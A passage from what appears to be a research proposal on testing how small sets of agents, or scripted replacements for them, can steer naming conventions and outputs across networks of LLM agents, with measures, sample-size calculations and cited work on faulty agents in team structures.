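In a test where each agent can use one of two names for a product, the researcher would apply the same intervention to each set, such as replacing the chosen agents with scripts that use specified names. The sets would need equal numbers of agents and equal running costs. Because the methods choose sets of different sizes, the researcher could compare them at one, four and eight agents, sampling at random from the larger set and adding the next-best agents to the smaller ones. Some runs should have no intervention, since Vaid's results show how much can happen without one.

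Each of the four goals needs its own measure:

- **Full control:** the fleet produces a randomly chosen pattern of names. A controller that can only make everyone agree would succeed for 2 of the 2,048 possible patterns.
- **Attractor control:** the fleet reaches each of the stable patterns it has settled into before.
- **Shifting an average:** more of the agents outside the chosen set use a particular name.
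- **Tipping:** the agents outside the chosen set abandon an established name in at least half of the runs.

About 93 runs per method at each size would give an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 70 per cent success rate from a 50 per cent one. Testing four methods at three sizes would take 1,116 runs for each goal, roughly as many as Srinivasan and colleagues analysed for sepsis. Their published software lets a researcher specify each agent's model, instructions and links in one file.

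This would show which method chooses best, but a smaller set might also work. With 11 agents, the researcher could also test all 66 sets of one or two. *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams with separate roles, similarly tested all 27 ways to assign three models to three roles. If every set of one or two agents failed and a set of three succeeded, three would be the minimum for that fleet, goal and intervention.

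The test would need repeating on other networks. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) found that faulty agents reduced accuracy by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical teams, 10.5 per cent in flat teams and 23.7 per cent in linear ones.

Attempting full control would be the most direct test of the matching calculation, which predicts that setting all eight translators separately requires acting on at least seven of them. But if the dispatcher writes a separate brief for each translator, controlling the dispatcher alone might be enough, as in the model with one state per link.
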